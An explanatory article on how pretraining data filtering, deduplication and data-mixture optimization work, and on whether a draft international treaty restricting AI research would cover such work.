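# Pretraining data filtering and mixture optimization as capability-advancing research

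## What a restriction on AI research would have to decide about data work

The text that developers choose for training a large language model affects how capable it becomes. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text called the corpus. Pretraining data filtering means deciding which documents enter the corpus, and mixture optimization means deciding how heavily to draw on each kind of source. Both can produce a better model from the same amount of computing. Some proposals to slow AI down would restrict research as well as cap the computing that goes into a model, but it is hard to tell from their wording whether they cover this work.

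### From web crawl to training set

Most pretraining text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organization, has published free archives of web pages since 2008, and many developers start from those archives or run crawlers of their own. A raw crawl makes poor training text because it contains page code, menus, cookie notices, spam and many copies of the same documents, such as press releases.

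The developer first extracts the readable text and sorts the pages by language. Simple rules then discard pages that are very short, repeat the same line or consist mostly of symbols. Deduplication removes documents or passages that exactly or nearly repeat others in the corpus. A small model called a quality classifier then scores each document by how much it resembles examples the developer picked as good training text. The developer keeps the documents that score above a cutoff, and the share of the original text that remains is the retention rate. Finally, the developer combines the web text with sources such as code, books and scientific papers, and sets the data mixture, the proportions in which training samples each source. To test a change to any of these steps, developers train models with and without it and compare their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or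 tasks with a scoring rule.

The usual measure of the size of a training run is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. For the standard kind of model, this is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^22 FLOP, and training one with 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^24. The formula does not depend on what the tokens contain, so a limit on FLOP would apply equally to training on a trillion tokens of spam and a trillion tokens of textbooks.

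Compute-equivalent gain expresses the effect of a data filter as a factor. If a model trained on filtered text with 10^22 FLOP performs as well as one trained on unfiltered text with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the filter has a gain of 2. Measuring this factor fairly is harder than the example suggests.

### Why a cap on compute leads to limits on research

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total FLOP anyone may use to train one model. The most detailed proposal for one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt. The treaty would prohibit training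 runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Runs below 10^22 would need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

These numbers are low by the standards of recent models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first being GPT-4. The drafters set the cap low partly to leave a buffer against better methods. They would have preferred to limit capability itself, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training, so they used compute as a proxy.

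Anything that gets more capability out of each FLOP weakens that proxy. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that rate held, a run at today's unmonitored limit of 10^22 FLOP would match today's 10^24 run after a little over four years. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory could then, without telling anyone, match the capability of a run the agreement now forbids. The threefold figure covers all improvements in method and does not isolate the share due to data work. But Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names data as a separate input alongside compute and algorithms, and argues that if only compute were controlled, progress would continue through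 the other two.

One option is to lower the compute cap as methods improve and leave research unrestricted. An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap roughly does this. It defines "algorithmic improvement" very broadly, as any advance in methods that reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that raises its capabilities. A data filter that saves compute easily fits that definition. But the draft's main obligations do not ban such improvements. They prohibit systems above 10^24 FLOP and require the parties to review that threshold at least once a year, because dangerous systems are expected to need less compute over time.

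Scher and colleagues think that lowering the cap would not be enough. Each reduction brings smaller clusters of chips under monitoring, and if the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which they consider undesirable and doubt is possible. They also worry that a sudden jump would leave no time to adjust the threshold. Their example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which by the same estimate cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The case for restricting research rests on both points, but the worry about sudden jumps applies much less obviously to data work, where improvements tend to come in small steps.

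### Two texts of Article VIII

The draft's research restrictions are in Article VIII, which has two versions that differ on the point at issue here.

The broad version of such a restriction is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In Article VIII, restricted research includes any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Article II's definition of those methods names data curation and data generation, along with architectures and optimizers.

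The narrow version is in a report by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025. Its current text restricts an improvement in methods for training general-purpose AI systems only if it would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligent performance or "dramatically reduce" the computational resources such systems require. The report keeps the definition that lists data curation, but Article VIII does not use the defined phrase.

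Suppose a developer builds a new quality classifier with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.3, meaning that the same performance takes 23 percent less compute. The website's wording would restrict this research, even at a gain of 1.01, because the clause has no minimum. The report's wording probably would not, because few people would call a 23 percent reduction dramatic. At the threefold annual rate, it amounts to about three months of ordinary progress. By comparison, the transformer's gain of 7.2 corresponds to an 86 percent reduction.

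The classifier is probably unrestricted, but the text doesn't settle the question because Scher and colleagues give no number for "significantly" or "dramatically". Their notes on the article are much broader than the article itself, and there they write that a halt would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". A reviewer who relied on the notes to judge what the drafters intended would restrict the classifier.

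The draft also does not settle whether a reviewer should look at single papers or at a whole line of work. Eight improvements by a factor of 1.3 each would together give a factor of about 8, more than the transformer, if their gains multiplied fully. Yet each would fall outside the narrow clause if the reviewer judged it alone. The combined gain would usually be smaller, since two filters often remove the same bad pages.

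Filtering is better read as a "method for training", though this is open to argument because the developer finishes filtering before training starts and the article's title mentions only algorithms and hardware. The definition in Article II ends its list with "and other training methods", which implies that the earlier items, including data curation, are training methods too.

The report's version also exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it does not advance general capability. A classifier that selects clinical text for a diagnostic model would be exempt, while one that selects generally educational web pages would not, even though their code could be almost identical.

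### What restriction would mean in practice

In both versions, an international body's Research Controls division sorts restricted research into two classes. Controlled research stays legal, but governments must monitor it and open it to the division's review. Governments must prevent research in the other class ("banned" on the website, "prohibited" in the report), and nobody may fund, host, teach or publish it. Confusingly, Scher uses "restricted research" in the 2026 paper for the banned class alone. The choice of class matters a great deal for data work because much of the field relies on open releases of datasets and classifiers, which controlled status would put under review and a ban would end.

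The division can also change the boundaries. In urgent cases, the body's director-general can change them immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs an executive council's approval. In the website's version, the council has fifteen members and decides by majority if it cannot reach consensus. In the report, it initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto. A data technique could therefore change status without any change to the treaty text.

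Without Article VIII, the compute thresholds would restrict very little data research. Developers usually test a filter or a mixture by training a small model, called a proxy model, and using its results to predict which data will suit a larger one. These runs often stay below 10^22 FLOP. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10^21 FLOP in total.

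Filtering itself falls outside the thresholds too. The agreement defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, and scoring documents does not do that. Scoring takes about two operations per parameter per token, so running a 1-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, twice the monitoring threshold, without counting as a training run. Most quality classifiers are far smaller, but a developer under a cap would still have a reason to use more compute for choosing data, since that compute does not count toward the limit.

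The restrictions would apply again when somebody used the result in a larger run. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the report would require developers to use only techniques on an approved list, hand over all training code, and give inspectors supervised access to all training data. Researchers might therefore be free to study a new filter but unable to use it in any monitored run. Or inspectors might miss the filter, because they would check the training code against the list, and filtering is finished before that code runs.

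### What a reviewer would have to establish

The drafters acknowledge that these questions are unsettled. In an online discussion of the report, Aaron Scher said the team did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII. Scher's 2026 paper leaves the choice of which research to restrict out of its scope, and warns that data improvements may be hard for an agreement to define and classify. In If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the drafters describe even the numbers they chose for thresholds as best guesses.

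National legislation could raise the same problem. A US bill of September 2026, summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules in place. The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, but someone would still have to decide which work counts as advancing toward it.

A person with that job would need to ask the questions about a particular filter or mixture method in roughly this order, because answering no to an early one can make the rest unnecessary.

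1. What does the technique do, and is it new? A developer who runs a published filter over a fresh crawl has improved no method. One who builds a better classifier has.
2. How large is the gain in compute, and compared with what? Almost any filter looks good next to raw crawl text. The relevant comparison is with the best method already in public use.
3. Is the model more capable in general, or has the developer selected text that resembles the benchmarks? An agreement that aims at capability has little reason to restrict a technique that only raises test scores.
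4. Does the gain last at the scale the agreement is about? Proxy models are often a hundred or a thousand times smaller than the runs that a cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid.
5. Is what remains large enough to restrict, alone or together with similar work? This is where the difference between "improve" and "dramatically reduce" decides the outcome.
6. Could inspectors apply the resulting rule? It would have to separate capability research from routine cleaning, and from the filtering that developers do to keep illegal or dangerous material out of their models, which uses much the same tools.

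## How quality filtering and deduplication work, and what they report

Most parts of a modern quality filter are old, so a reviewer deciding whether a filter is new must know which part its developer changed. When OpenAI prepared the web text for GPT-3 in 2020, it trained a small classifier to tell ordinary web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. Developers still follow the same steps, but they have changed mainly the classifier's training examples and the share of the text they keep.

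### The steps of a classifier filter

The developer first collects examples of good text, which *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) calls the high-quality set. This set may hold a few hundred thousand documents, usually too few to train a language model on, and is used only to guide the choice of web pages. The developer then uses an equally large random sample of ordinary web pages as bad examples, though nobody checks them and some aren't bad.

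A classifier works on numbers, so the developer has to convert each document into numbers. The tool that needs the least computation is fastText, an open-source library that learns a list of numbers for every word and short phrase, averages the lists over a document and computes a score from the average. An embedding model needs more computation. It is a neural network that turns a whole document into one list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Nait Saada and colleagues used lists of 384 numbers. In either case, training adjusts the weights until the good examples tend to score near 1 and the ordinary pages near 0.

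After scoring every document, the developer sets the threshold for keeping one, and can choose it as much for quantity as for quality. *The Pile* (2021), an early open corpus, kept 24 percent of its web text because that gave its developers the amount they needed. By changing one setting, they could have kept anything from 6 to 59 percent.

The steps so far don't show whether the selected text makes a better model, so developers have to train test models on it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained more than 70 such models while building one corpus. Because a small model's score can vary by chance, they trained two models on different random samples of each version of the data and averaged the results. Asking people to read the pages is a poor substitute for training test models, since Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, found that human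 judgments of quality had only limited value for identifying good training text.

### Three designs

FineWeb-Edu, from 2024, is a subset of FineWeb, a general corpus of 15 trillion tokens that Penedo and colleagues drew from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, grade 460,000 random pages for educational value, rather than looking for an existing collection of good text. The model graded each page from 0 to 5, adding up points for separate criteria. They instructed it to focus on knowledge at primary and middle school level so that it would not favor highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers.

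Grading all 15 trillion tokens this way would have taken about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the team trained a small scorer to imitate the grades. The scorer applies a linear formula to the output of an existing embedding model, and it was fitted to 410,000 of the graded pages. On the other 50,000, with a cutoff of 3, it reached an F1 score of 82 percent. F1 combines the share of selected pages that Llama had graded 3 or higher with the share of pages graded 3 or higher that the scorer selected. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 as a compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning and performance on other tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Hugging Face, the company where they work, also released a looser selection of 5.4 trillion tokens.

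Agreement with Llama's grades does not guarantee that the pages are educational. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had another large model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The mean score from the FineWeb-Edu scorer rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 percent of the pages passed the cutoff of 3 only after rewriting. Some of that rise may be deserved, since rewriting also removes clutter. But the grades the scorer learned from also look generous. Students applying the same criteria to 100 pages scored them 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama model did. These were pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on typical pages may be smaller.

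DataComp-LM (DCLM), also from 2024, is a testbed for comparing datasets. Participants select text from a common pool of 240 trillion tokens and train models with fixed code, so that any difference in scores comes from the data. Li and colleagues used it to build their own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, with a fastText classifier. They trained the classifier on about 200,000 good examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For bad examples, they used 200,000 random web pages that had already passed the usual filtering rules and deduplication.

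They compared this classifier with more elaborate methods on models of 1.4 billion parameters. Their main measure, CORE, averages 22 tests on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Without a classifier, the score was 27.5. Asking a language model whether each page would be helpful raised it to 28.6, and selecting pages that a small language model could predict well raised it to 29.0. The fastText classifier reached 30.2.

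The choice of documents used as examples of good text mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With 7-billion-parameter models and the same fastText method throughout, examples from OpenHermes and ELI5 gave a CORE score of 41.0. A mixture like the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3 gave 37.5, and Wikipedia alone gave 35.7. Keeping 20 percent of the documents instead of 10 lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7. Such research is awkward to classify because the advance consisted largely of a better list of example documents. The code was standard, so a description of the method without the list would contain nothing new.

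To judge each candidate list of examples, Li and colleagues had to build a classifier, filter the corpus and train a language model on the result. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) test the candidate examples before building a classifier. They take a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and train it on another 10 billion, of which 30 percent are candidate text and the rest are the usual mixture. If the model ends up better than one that received only the usual mixture, they use the candidate text as a source of good examples. One test takes about 110 hours on a single H100 chip, compared with 1,200 for training a fresh model on 100 billion tokens. The method assumes that text which improves a model directly will also teach a classifier to find more text that does.

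The examples that passed include text from both older recipes: pages that a language model graded highly, and the OpenHermes and ELI5 text. Wang and colleagues added textbooks, AI-written educational text and selected web pages. They trained a fastText classifier on 600,000 documents, half of them good, and used its selections as examples for a second version. The second version raised the average score on nine English tests from 44.8 to 45.9, but a third lowered it to 45.7. *MiniCPM4* (2025), the report on a family of models for phones and other small devices, describes the same approach to choosing examples, again with a fastText filter.

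| | FineWeb-Edu (2024) | DCLM-Baseline (2024) | Ultra-FineWeb, English part (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples | Pages graded by a large model | OpenHermes and ELI5 | Several sources, tested by training |
| Retention rate at the classifier step | 9% of tokens | 10% of documents | About 7% of tokens |
| Baseline | FineWeb | The same web text without the classifier | FineWeb |
| Test model | 1.7 billion parameters, 350 billion tokens | 1.4 billion parameters, 29 billion tokens | 1.2 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
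| Reported gain | MMLU 33 to 37; ARC 46 to 57 | CORE 27.5 to 30.2 | Average of nine tests 42.3 to 45.9 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where random guessing scores about 25 percent, and ARC consists of school science questions. All three test models took less than 10^22 FLOP to train, so they would have fallen below the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

Retention rates depend heavily on which stage they are measured from. DCLM's 10 percent retention rate applies to text that had already gone through rule-based filtering and deduplication. The finished dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens is 1.6 percent of the raw pool of 240 trillion.

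The three gains in the table come from different tests and different models, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Li and colleagues compared the two 2024 datasets directly by training 7-billion-parameter models on about 280 billion tokens of each. The DCLM model scored 50.8 on MMLU, against 37.3 for FineWeb-Edu. The classifiers may not explain all of that difference, because the two teams also extracted and deduplicated their text differently. Wang and colleagues' comparison is cleaner, since FineWeb-Edu and Ultra-FineWeb are both selected from FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu averaged 44.6 on the nine tests, 2.3 points above FineWeb with no classifier and 1.3 points below Ultra-FineWeb.

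A few tests can also account for most of an average gain. The Ultra-FineWeb model scored about 11 points higher than the FineWeb model on each of the two ARC tests, which together make up two thirds of the total gain over nine tests. Scores on HellaSwag and Winogrande, which test everyday common sense, barely changed. This pattern could mean that the filter selects text resembling certain tests.

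DCLM's headline result is much larger than the one in the table. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64 percent on MMLU, close to the 66 percent of Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less compute. But this comparison does not isolate the filter's effect, because Li and colleagues also added code and mathematics to the training text, made mathematics 30 percent of the data in the final phases, and averaged two final versions of the model. Meta's choices for Llama 3 differed in other ways too.

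Newer corpora have overtaken the 2024 datasets. In a later revision of their paper, Li and colleagues name WebOrganizer, Nemotron-CC and OLMo 2 as works that built on DCLM and went further. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes Nemotron-CC as a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic text that a model produced by rephrasing web documents. Rephrasing lets developers go beyond the limited supply of good text in a crawl. IBM's developers of the GneissWeb corpus objected that discarding 90 percent of the text leaves too little for a long training run, so they combined several milder filters and kept 10 of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 2.7 points higher when trained on GneissWeb than on FineWeb across 11 tests, and 1.75 points higher across a wider set of 20.

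Filtering in other languages developed later. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained one classifier on many languages and used it to select Chinese text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on that text averaged 42.4 percent on Chinese tests, compared with 41.9 percent when the classifier was trained only on Chinese and 40.2 percent with no filter. As with Ultra-FineWeb, improving the filter raised the score less than adding one did.

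Some developers may be using better filters than the best public ones. Penedo and colleagues note that developers often treat their curation methods as trade secrets, and that even many models with public weights come with almost no description of their data.

### Why the score is a ratio

It is natural to assume that a high score means a page looks like the good examples. That is only half right. Imagine drawing one document at random from the classifier's training examples, half of which are good and half ordinary. Write p_HQ for the probability of that document in the good set and p_LQ for its probability on the ordinary web. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the document came from the good set is

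s = p_HQ / (p_HQ + p_LQ)

An ideal classifier would output this number. Nait Saada and colleagues point out that the score then depends only on the ratio r = p_HQ / p_LQ, because dividing the numerator and denominator by p_LQ gives s = r / (r + 1). The classifier therefore ranks pages by how much more common they are in the good set than on the web.

Take a good set made of questions with clear answers, and two web pages. Page A is the list of frequently asked questions on a shop's website. Its question-and-answer form is common in the good set, but the web is full of such pages too. Page B is a long explanation of how vaccines work, less typical of the good set and very rare on the web. The probabilities, in arbitrary units, might be these:

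| | p_HQ | p_LQ | Ratio r | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A (shop questions) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Page B (vaccine explanation) | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.91 |

Page B scores higher than page A, even though page A is four times as likely under the good set. A threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a ratio of 4, would keep page B and discard page A.

The filter discards every page below the threshold and keeps all the others, so the remaining pages are in the same proportions to one another as on the ordinary web. As a whole, they may not resemble the good set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million parameters, trained on selections of varying strictness. With most of their good sets, stricter selection raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier of the two ARC tests. The models' ability to predict the text of the good set improved at first and then got worse. With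 two of the sets, a model trained on the strictest selection was worse at predicting the good set than a model trained on unfiltered text.

To explain this, they scored the documents of one good set with its own classifier and split them into ten groups by score. As selection became stricter, models got better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest. A good set contains some text that could have come from anywhere on the web, and the filter tends to exclude text like that. The high-scoring part was also closer to the benchmark questions, which would explain why test scores rose. In some cases, training on the filtered web text worked better than training on the good set, even though the good set was large enough to train on.

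Real classifiers only approximate the formula. It fits DCLM and Ultra-FineWeb, whose classifiers separate two sets of documents, better than FineWeb-Edu, whose scorer predicts a grade. Where it fits, the filter depends as much on the ordinary pages as on the good ones. Turki and colleagues therefore replaced the random bad examples with pages that a first classifier had ranked between the median and the top quarter, which were typically fluent but of little use. With fluent text in both sets, fluency no longer raises the ratio, and the classifier must rely on some other difference. This improved results in French and Spanish.

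The ratio also gives low scores to useful pages of kinds that are rare in the good set. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the DCLM classifier keeps too little of the web's text about programming. Models trained on its selection did worse on code than models trained on text that the researchers had chosen for variety.

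### Three ways to find repeated text

A quality filter scores each page on its own. If a good page occurs ten thousand times in the crawl, every copy would pass, so finding the copies requires a separate deduplication step.

Exact deduplication removes text that repeats word for word. In the simplest version, the developer computes a hash, a short number derived from the text, for each document or paragraph and drops any whose hash has already appeared. This method misses copies that differ by even one character, as well as passages that recur inside otherwise different documents.

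In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used a suffix array to find repeated passages. They joined the whole corpus into one string, listed every position in it, and sorted the positions alphabetically by the text that follows. This puts copies of the same passage next to each other in the list, so a single pass comparing neighboring entries finds every repeated stretch of 50 tokens or more. Such stretches made up 19 percent of the tokens in a corpus of news articles, and still made up 7 percent in C4, a web corpus whose makers had already removed repeated text. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred more than 60,000 times in C4.

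Near-duplicates are documents that differ only in details, such as thousands of travel pages that are identical except for the cities and dates. Developers usually measure the similarity of two documents by splitting each into overlapping runs of five words, then dividing the number of distinct runs both share by the number that occur in either. Computing this for every pair is infeasible with billions of documents, so developers estimate it using MinHash.

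MinHash passes every five-word run in a document through a hash function, which in effect gives each run a random number, and records the smallest number for the document. Among all the distinct runs in two documents, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The documents record the same minimum exactly when the run with that number appears in both, so the probability of a match is s, the fraction of the distinct runs that appear in both. A single match is weak evidence that the documents are similar, so the developer repeats the process with many hash functions.

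Penedo and colleagues used 112 functions for FineWeb and divided the results into 14 groups of eight. They counted two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. The probability of that follows in a few steps:

- All eight numbers in one group match with probability s^8.
- The group fails to match with probability 1 − s^8.
- All 14 groups fail with probability (1 − s^8)^14.
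- At least one group matches with probability 1 − (1 − s^8)^14.

If two documents have a similarity s of 0.7, each of the 14 groups matches with probability s^8, or about 0.058. The method catches the pair if at least one group matches, which happens 56 percent of the time. At a similarity of 0.8, each group matches with probability of about 0.168, and the method catches the pair 92 percent of the time.

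The grouping determines how sharp the cutoff is. Lee and colleagues used 450 groups of 20, as did the makers of RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus. The same formula with those numbers gives:

| Similarity | Chance of a match, 14 groups of 8 | Chance of a match, 450 groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | nearly 100% |

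Both settings are meant to match documents that are about 75 percent alike. The larger one makes fewer mistakes above and below that threshold, but it uses 9,000 hash values per document instead of 112. Penedo and colleagues decided the extra precision was not worth the computing and storage. After matching, they grouped documents into clusters and kept one at random from each. If A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B do not match.

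Semantic deduplication removes documents that carry the same content in different words, such as two reporters' accounts of one football match. The developer turns each document into a list of numbers with an embedding model, groups documents with similar lists, and drops any whose list is very close to another's. This is riskier than the other methods because two explanations of the same theorem may both be worth keeping. It didn't help in the DCLM comparison, where training on text filtered with SemDedup, a standard version of the method, gave a CORE score of 27.1, compared with 27.5 without it.

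Ma and colleagues extend this idea by choosing documents for how much they add to those already chosen. They favor pages whose vectors point in directions that few selected pages cover. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on the half of a web crawl selected this way, and these averaged 48.2 percent on seven tests, compared with 47.7 percent for a random half. When they kept 40 percent of the crawl, the average was 48.9 percent. These gains are small compared with those from quality classifiers, although the tests and baselines differ.

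### What deduplication does to a model

The clearest effect of deduplication is on memorization. Lee and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated 50-token passages. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and measured the share of tokens in passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training data. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.9 percent for the original corpus, 0.19 percent without near-duplicates, and 0.14 percent without repeated passages. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) re-examined the same models and confirmed that deduplication reduces memorization. It also warned that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some copies.

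This work offers thinner evidence of a gain in capability. Lee and colleagues measured how well the models predicted new text and did not run benchmarks of knowledge or reasoning. The models trained on deduplicated text saw fewer tokens but predicted new text about as well as the original model, and in some cases up to 10 percent better by the usual measure. A developer can therefore remove repeated text and save compute with little or no loss in how well the model predicts text. Deduplication also makes a model less likely to reproduce private or copyrighted passages, which gives regulators a reason to favor it.

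Removing more duplicates does not always improve a model, as Penedo and colleagues found while building FineWeb. They expected deduplicating all 96 snapshots together to help. Starting with the newest snapshot and working backward, they removed every document that matched one they had already kept. This cut the dataset from 36 trillion tokens, which had passed basic filtering rules, to 4 trillion, and the oldest snapshots lost up to 90 percent of their text. A model trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens did little better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

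To see what had gone wrong, they trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that the procedure had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on text it had thrown out. The model trained on the discarded text did better. When they read samples, they found more advertisements, disconnected keywords and badly formatted pages in the surviving text. A plausible reason is that worthwhile pages tend to stay online for years and appear in many snapshots, while junk pages come and go, so removing every page that also occurs in a later crawl strips the good pages from older crawls.

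They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, and the resulting model matched RefinedWeb. They hypothesize that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing huge clusters, with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing the few copies of an ordinary page can do harm. To see what distinguishes bad text, they compared the failed and successful versions of the 2013 snapshot on more than 50 simple statistics, and derived three new rules from the differences. One rule drops a document if 12 percent or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. Together the rules removed 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1 percent.

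The choice of deduplication algorithm seems to matter less than how widely a developer applies it. Li and colleagues compared two methods. One used a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which pieces of text have already occurred, and the other combined MinHash with the removal of repeated passages. The 7-billion-parameter models trained on the resulting data had CORE scores within 0.2 points of each other. They chose the Bloom filter for their final dataset because it handles very large corpora more easily. Emami Gohari and colleagues found that FineWeb still contained repeated passages after its near-duplicate removal, and for GneissWeb they removed passages repeated within each separate portion of a snapshot.

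Small experiments are a poor guide to the effects of deduplication, because a small random sample of a large corpus is unlikely to include multiple copies of the same document. Penedo and colleagues simulated an extreme case, a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document occurs 100 times. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document is unique, while in a sample of 1 trillion tokens, most documents occur several times. A developer who tested deduplication by training a small model on the smaller sample would find almost nothing to remove and could conclude that deduplication makes no difference.

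## How data mixtures are optimized, and how much the choice is worth

After filtering the text, the developer still has to set the data mixture. The number of training tokens is limited, so every token of code displaces a token of something else. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in their random mixtures of the sources in The Pile. Average scores on 13 benchmarks ranged from 43.7 to 47.9. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scores ranged from 18.9 to 33.5 percent. The random mixtures include some that no developer would pick, so the range overstates how much optimization can improve on a sensible default.

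### Setting the proportions by hand

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of the field, describe the simple rules that developers started with and still use. One rule gives every source an equal share, and another gives each source a share proportional to its size. Temperature sampling lies between the two. If source i makes up a fraction p_i of the available text, its share of training is

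share_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

T = 1 samples each source in proportion to its size, and larger values make the shares more equal. For sources that make up 80, 18 and 2 percent of the text, T = 2 gives shares of about 61, 29 and 10 percent. Developers of multilingual models have mostly used values between 1.4 and 3.3, so that small languages get more than their proportional share.

Raising the share of a small source means repeating it. If a developer divides a trillion training tokens equally among five sources, and one of them has only 5 billion tokens, the model will train on that source 40 times. Some rules therefore cap the number of repeats. Developers have also relied on judgment, as OpenAI did when it gave Wikipedia extra weight for GPT-3, or on trial and error, which is very expensive with large models. Equal and proportional shares require no experiments and do reasonably well,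 so Chen, Miao and colleagues still regard them as strong baselines.

### DoReMi

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used small models to set the data proportions for a large one. The method gives more weight to the sources on which a small model still has the most room to improve. It measures this using the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the token that came next. A high loss means poor prediction.

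The developer first trains a reference model on a default mixture, then trains a proxy model of the same size while the weights of the sources change. A source's excess loss is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss, averaged over the source's tokens, with negative differences counted as zero. It is high for text that the reference model learned to predict and the proxy hasn't learned yet. It is low for random digits, which neither model can predict, and for boilerplate, which both predict easily.

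Each training step of the proxy works as follows, with k sources and weights α_i that start out equal:

1. Draw a batch of text with equal expected shares from all sources.
2. Compute the excess loss λ_i of each source.
3. Multiply each weight α_i by exp(η × λ_i), where η is the step size. Xie and colleagues set it to 1.
4. Divide the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.
5. Smooth them by replacing each weight with (1 − c) × α_i + c/k, where c is 0.001. This keeps every weight above zero.
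6. Update the proxy's parameters on the batch, counting each source's loss according to its weight.

Suppose three sources have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at some point, and excess losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0. One update gives:

| Source | Old weight | Excess loss | Multiplier | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.553 | 0.46 |
| Books | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.492 | 0.448 | 0.37 |
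| Code | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.17 |

Dividing the products by their total, 1.2, gives the new weights. Web text's weight falls despite its positive excess loss, because books gained more. Smoothing changes these weights by less than 0.001.

The final mixture is the average of the weights over all training steps. The developer then discards both small models and trains the large one normally on text sampled in the new proportions.

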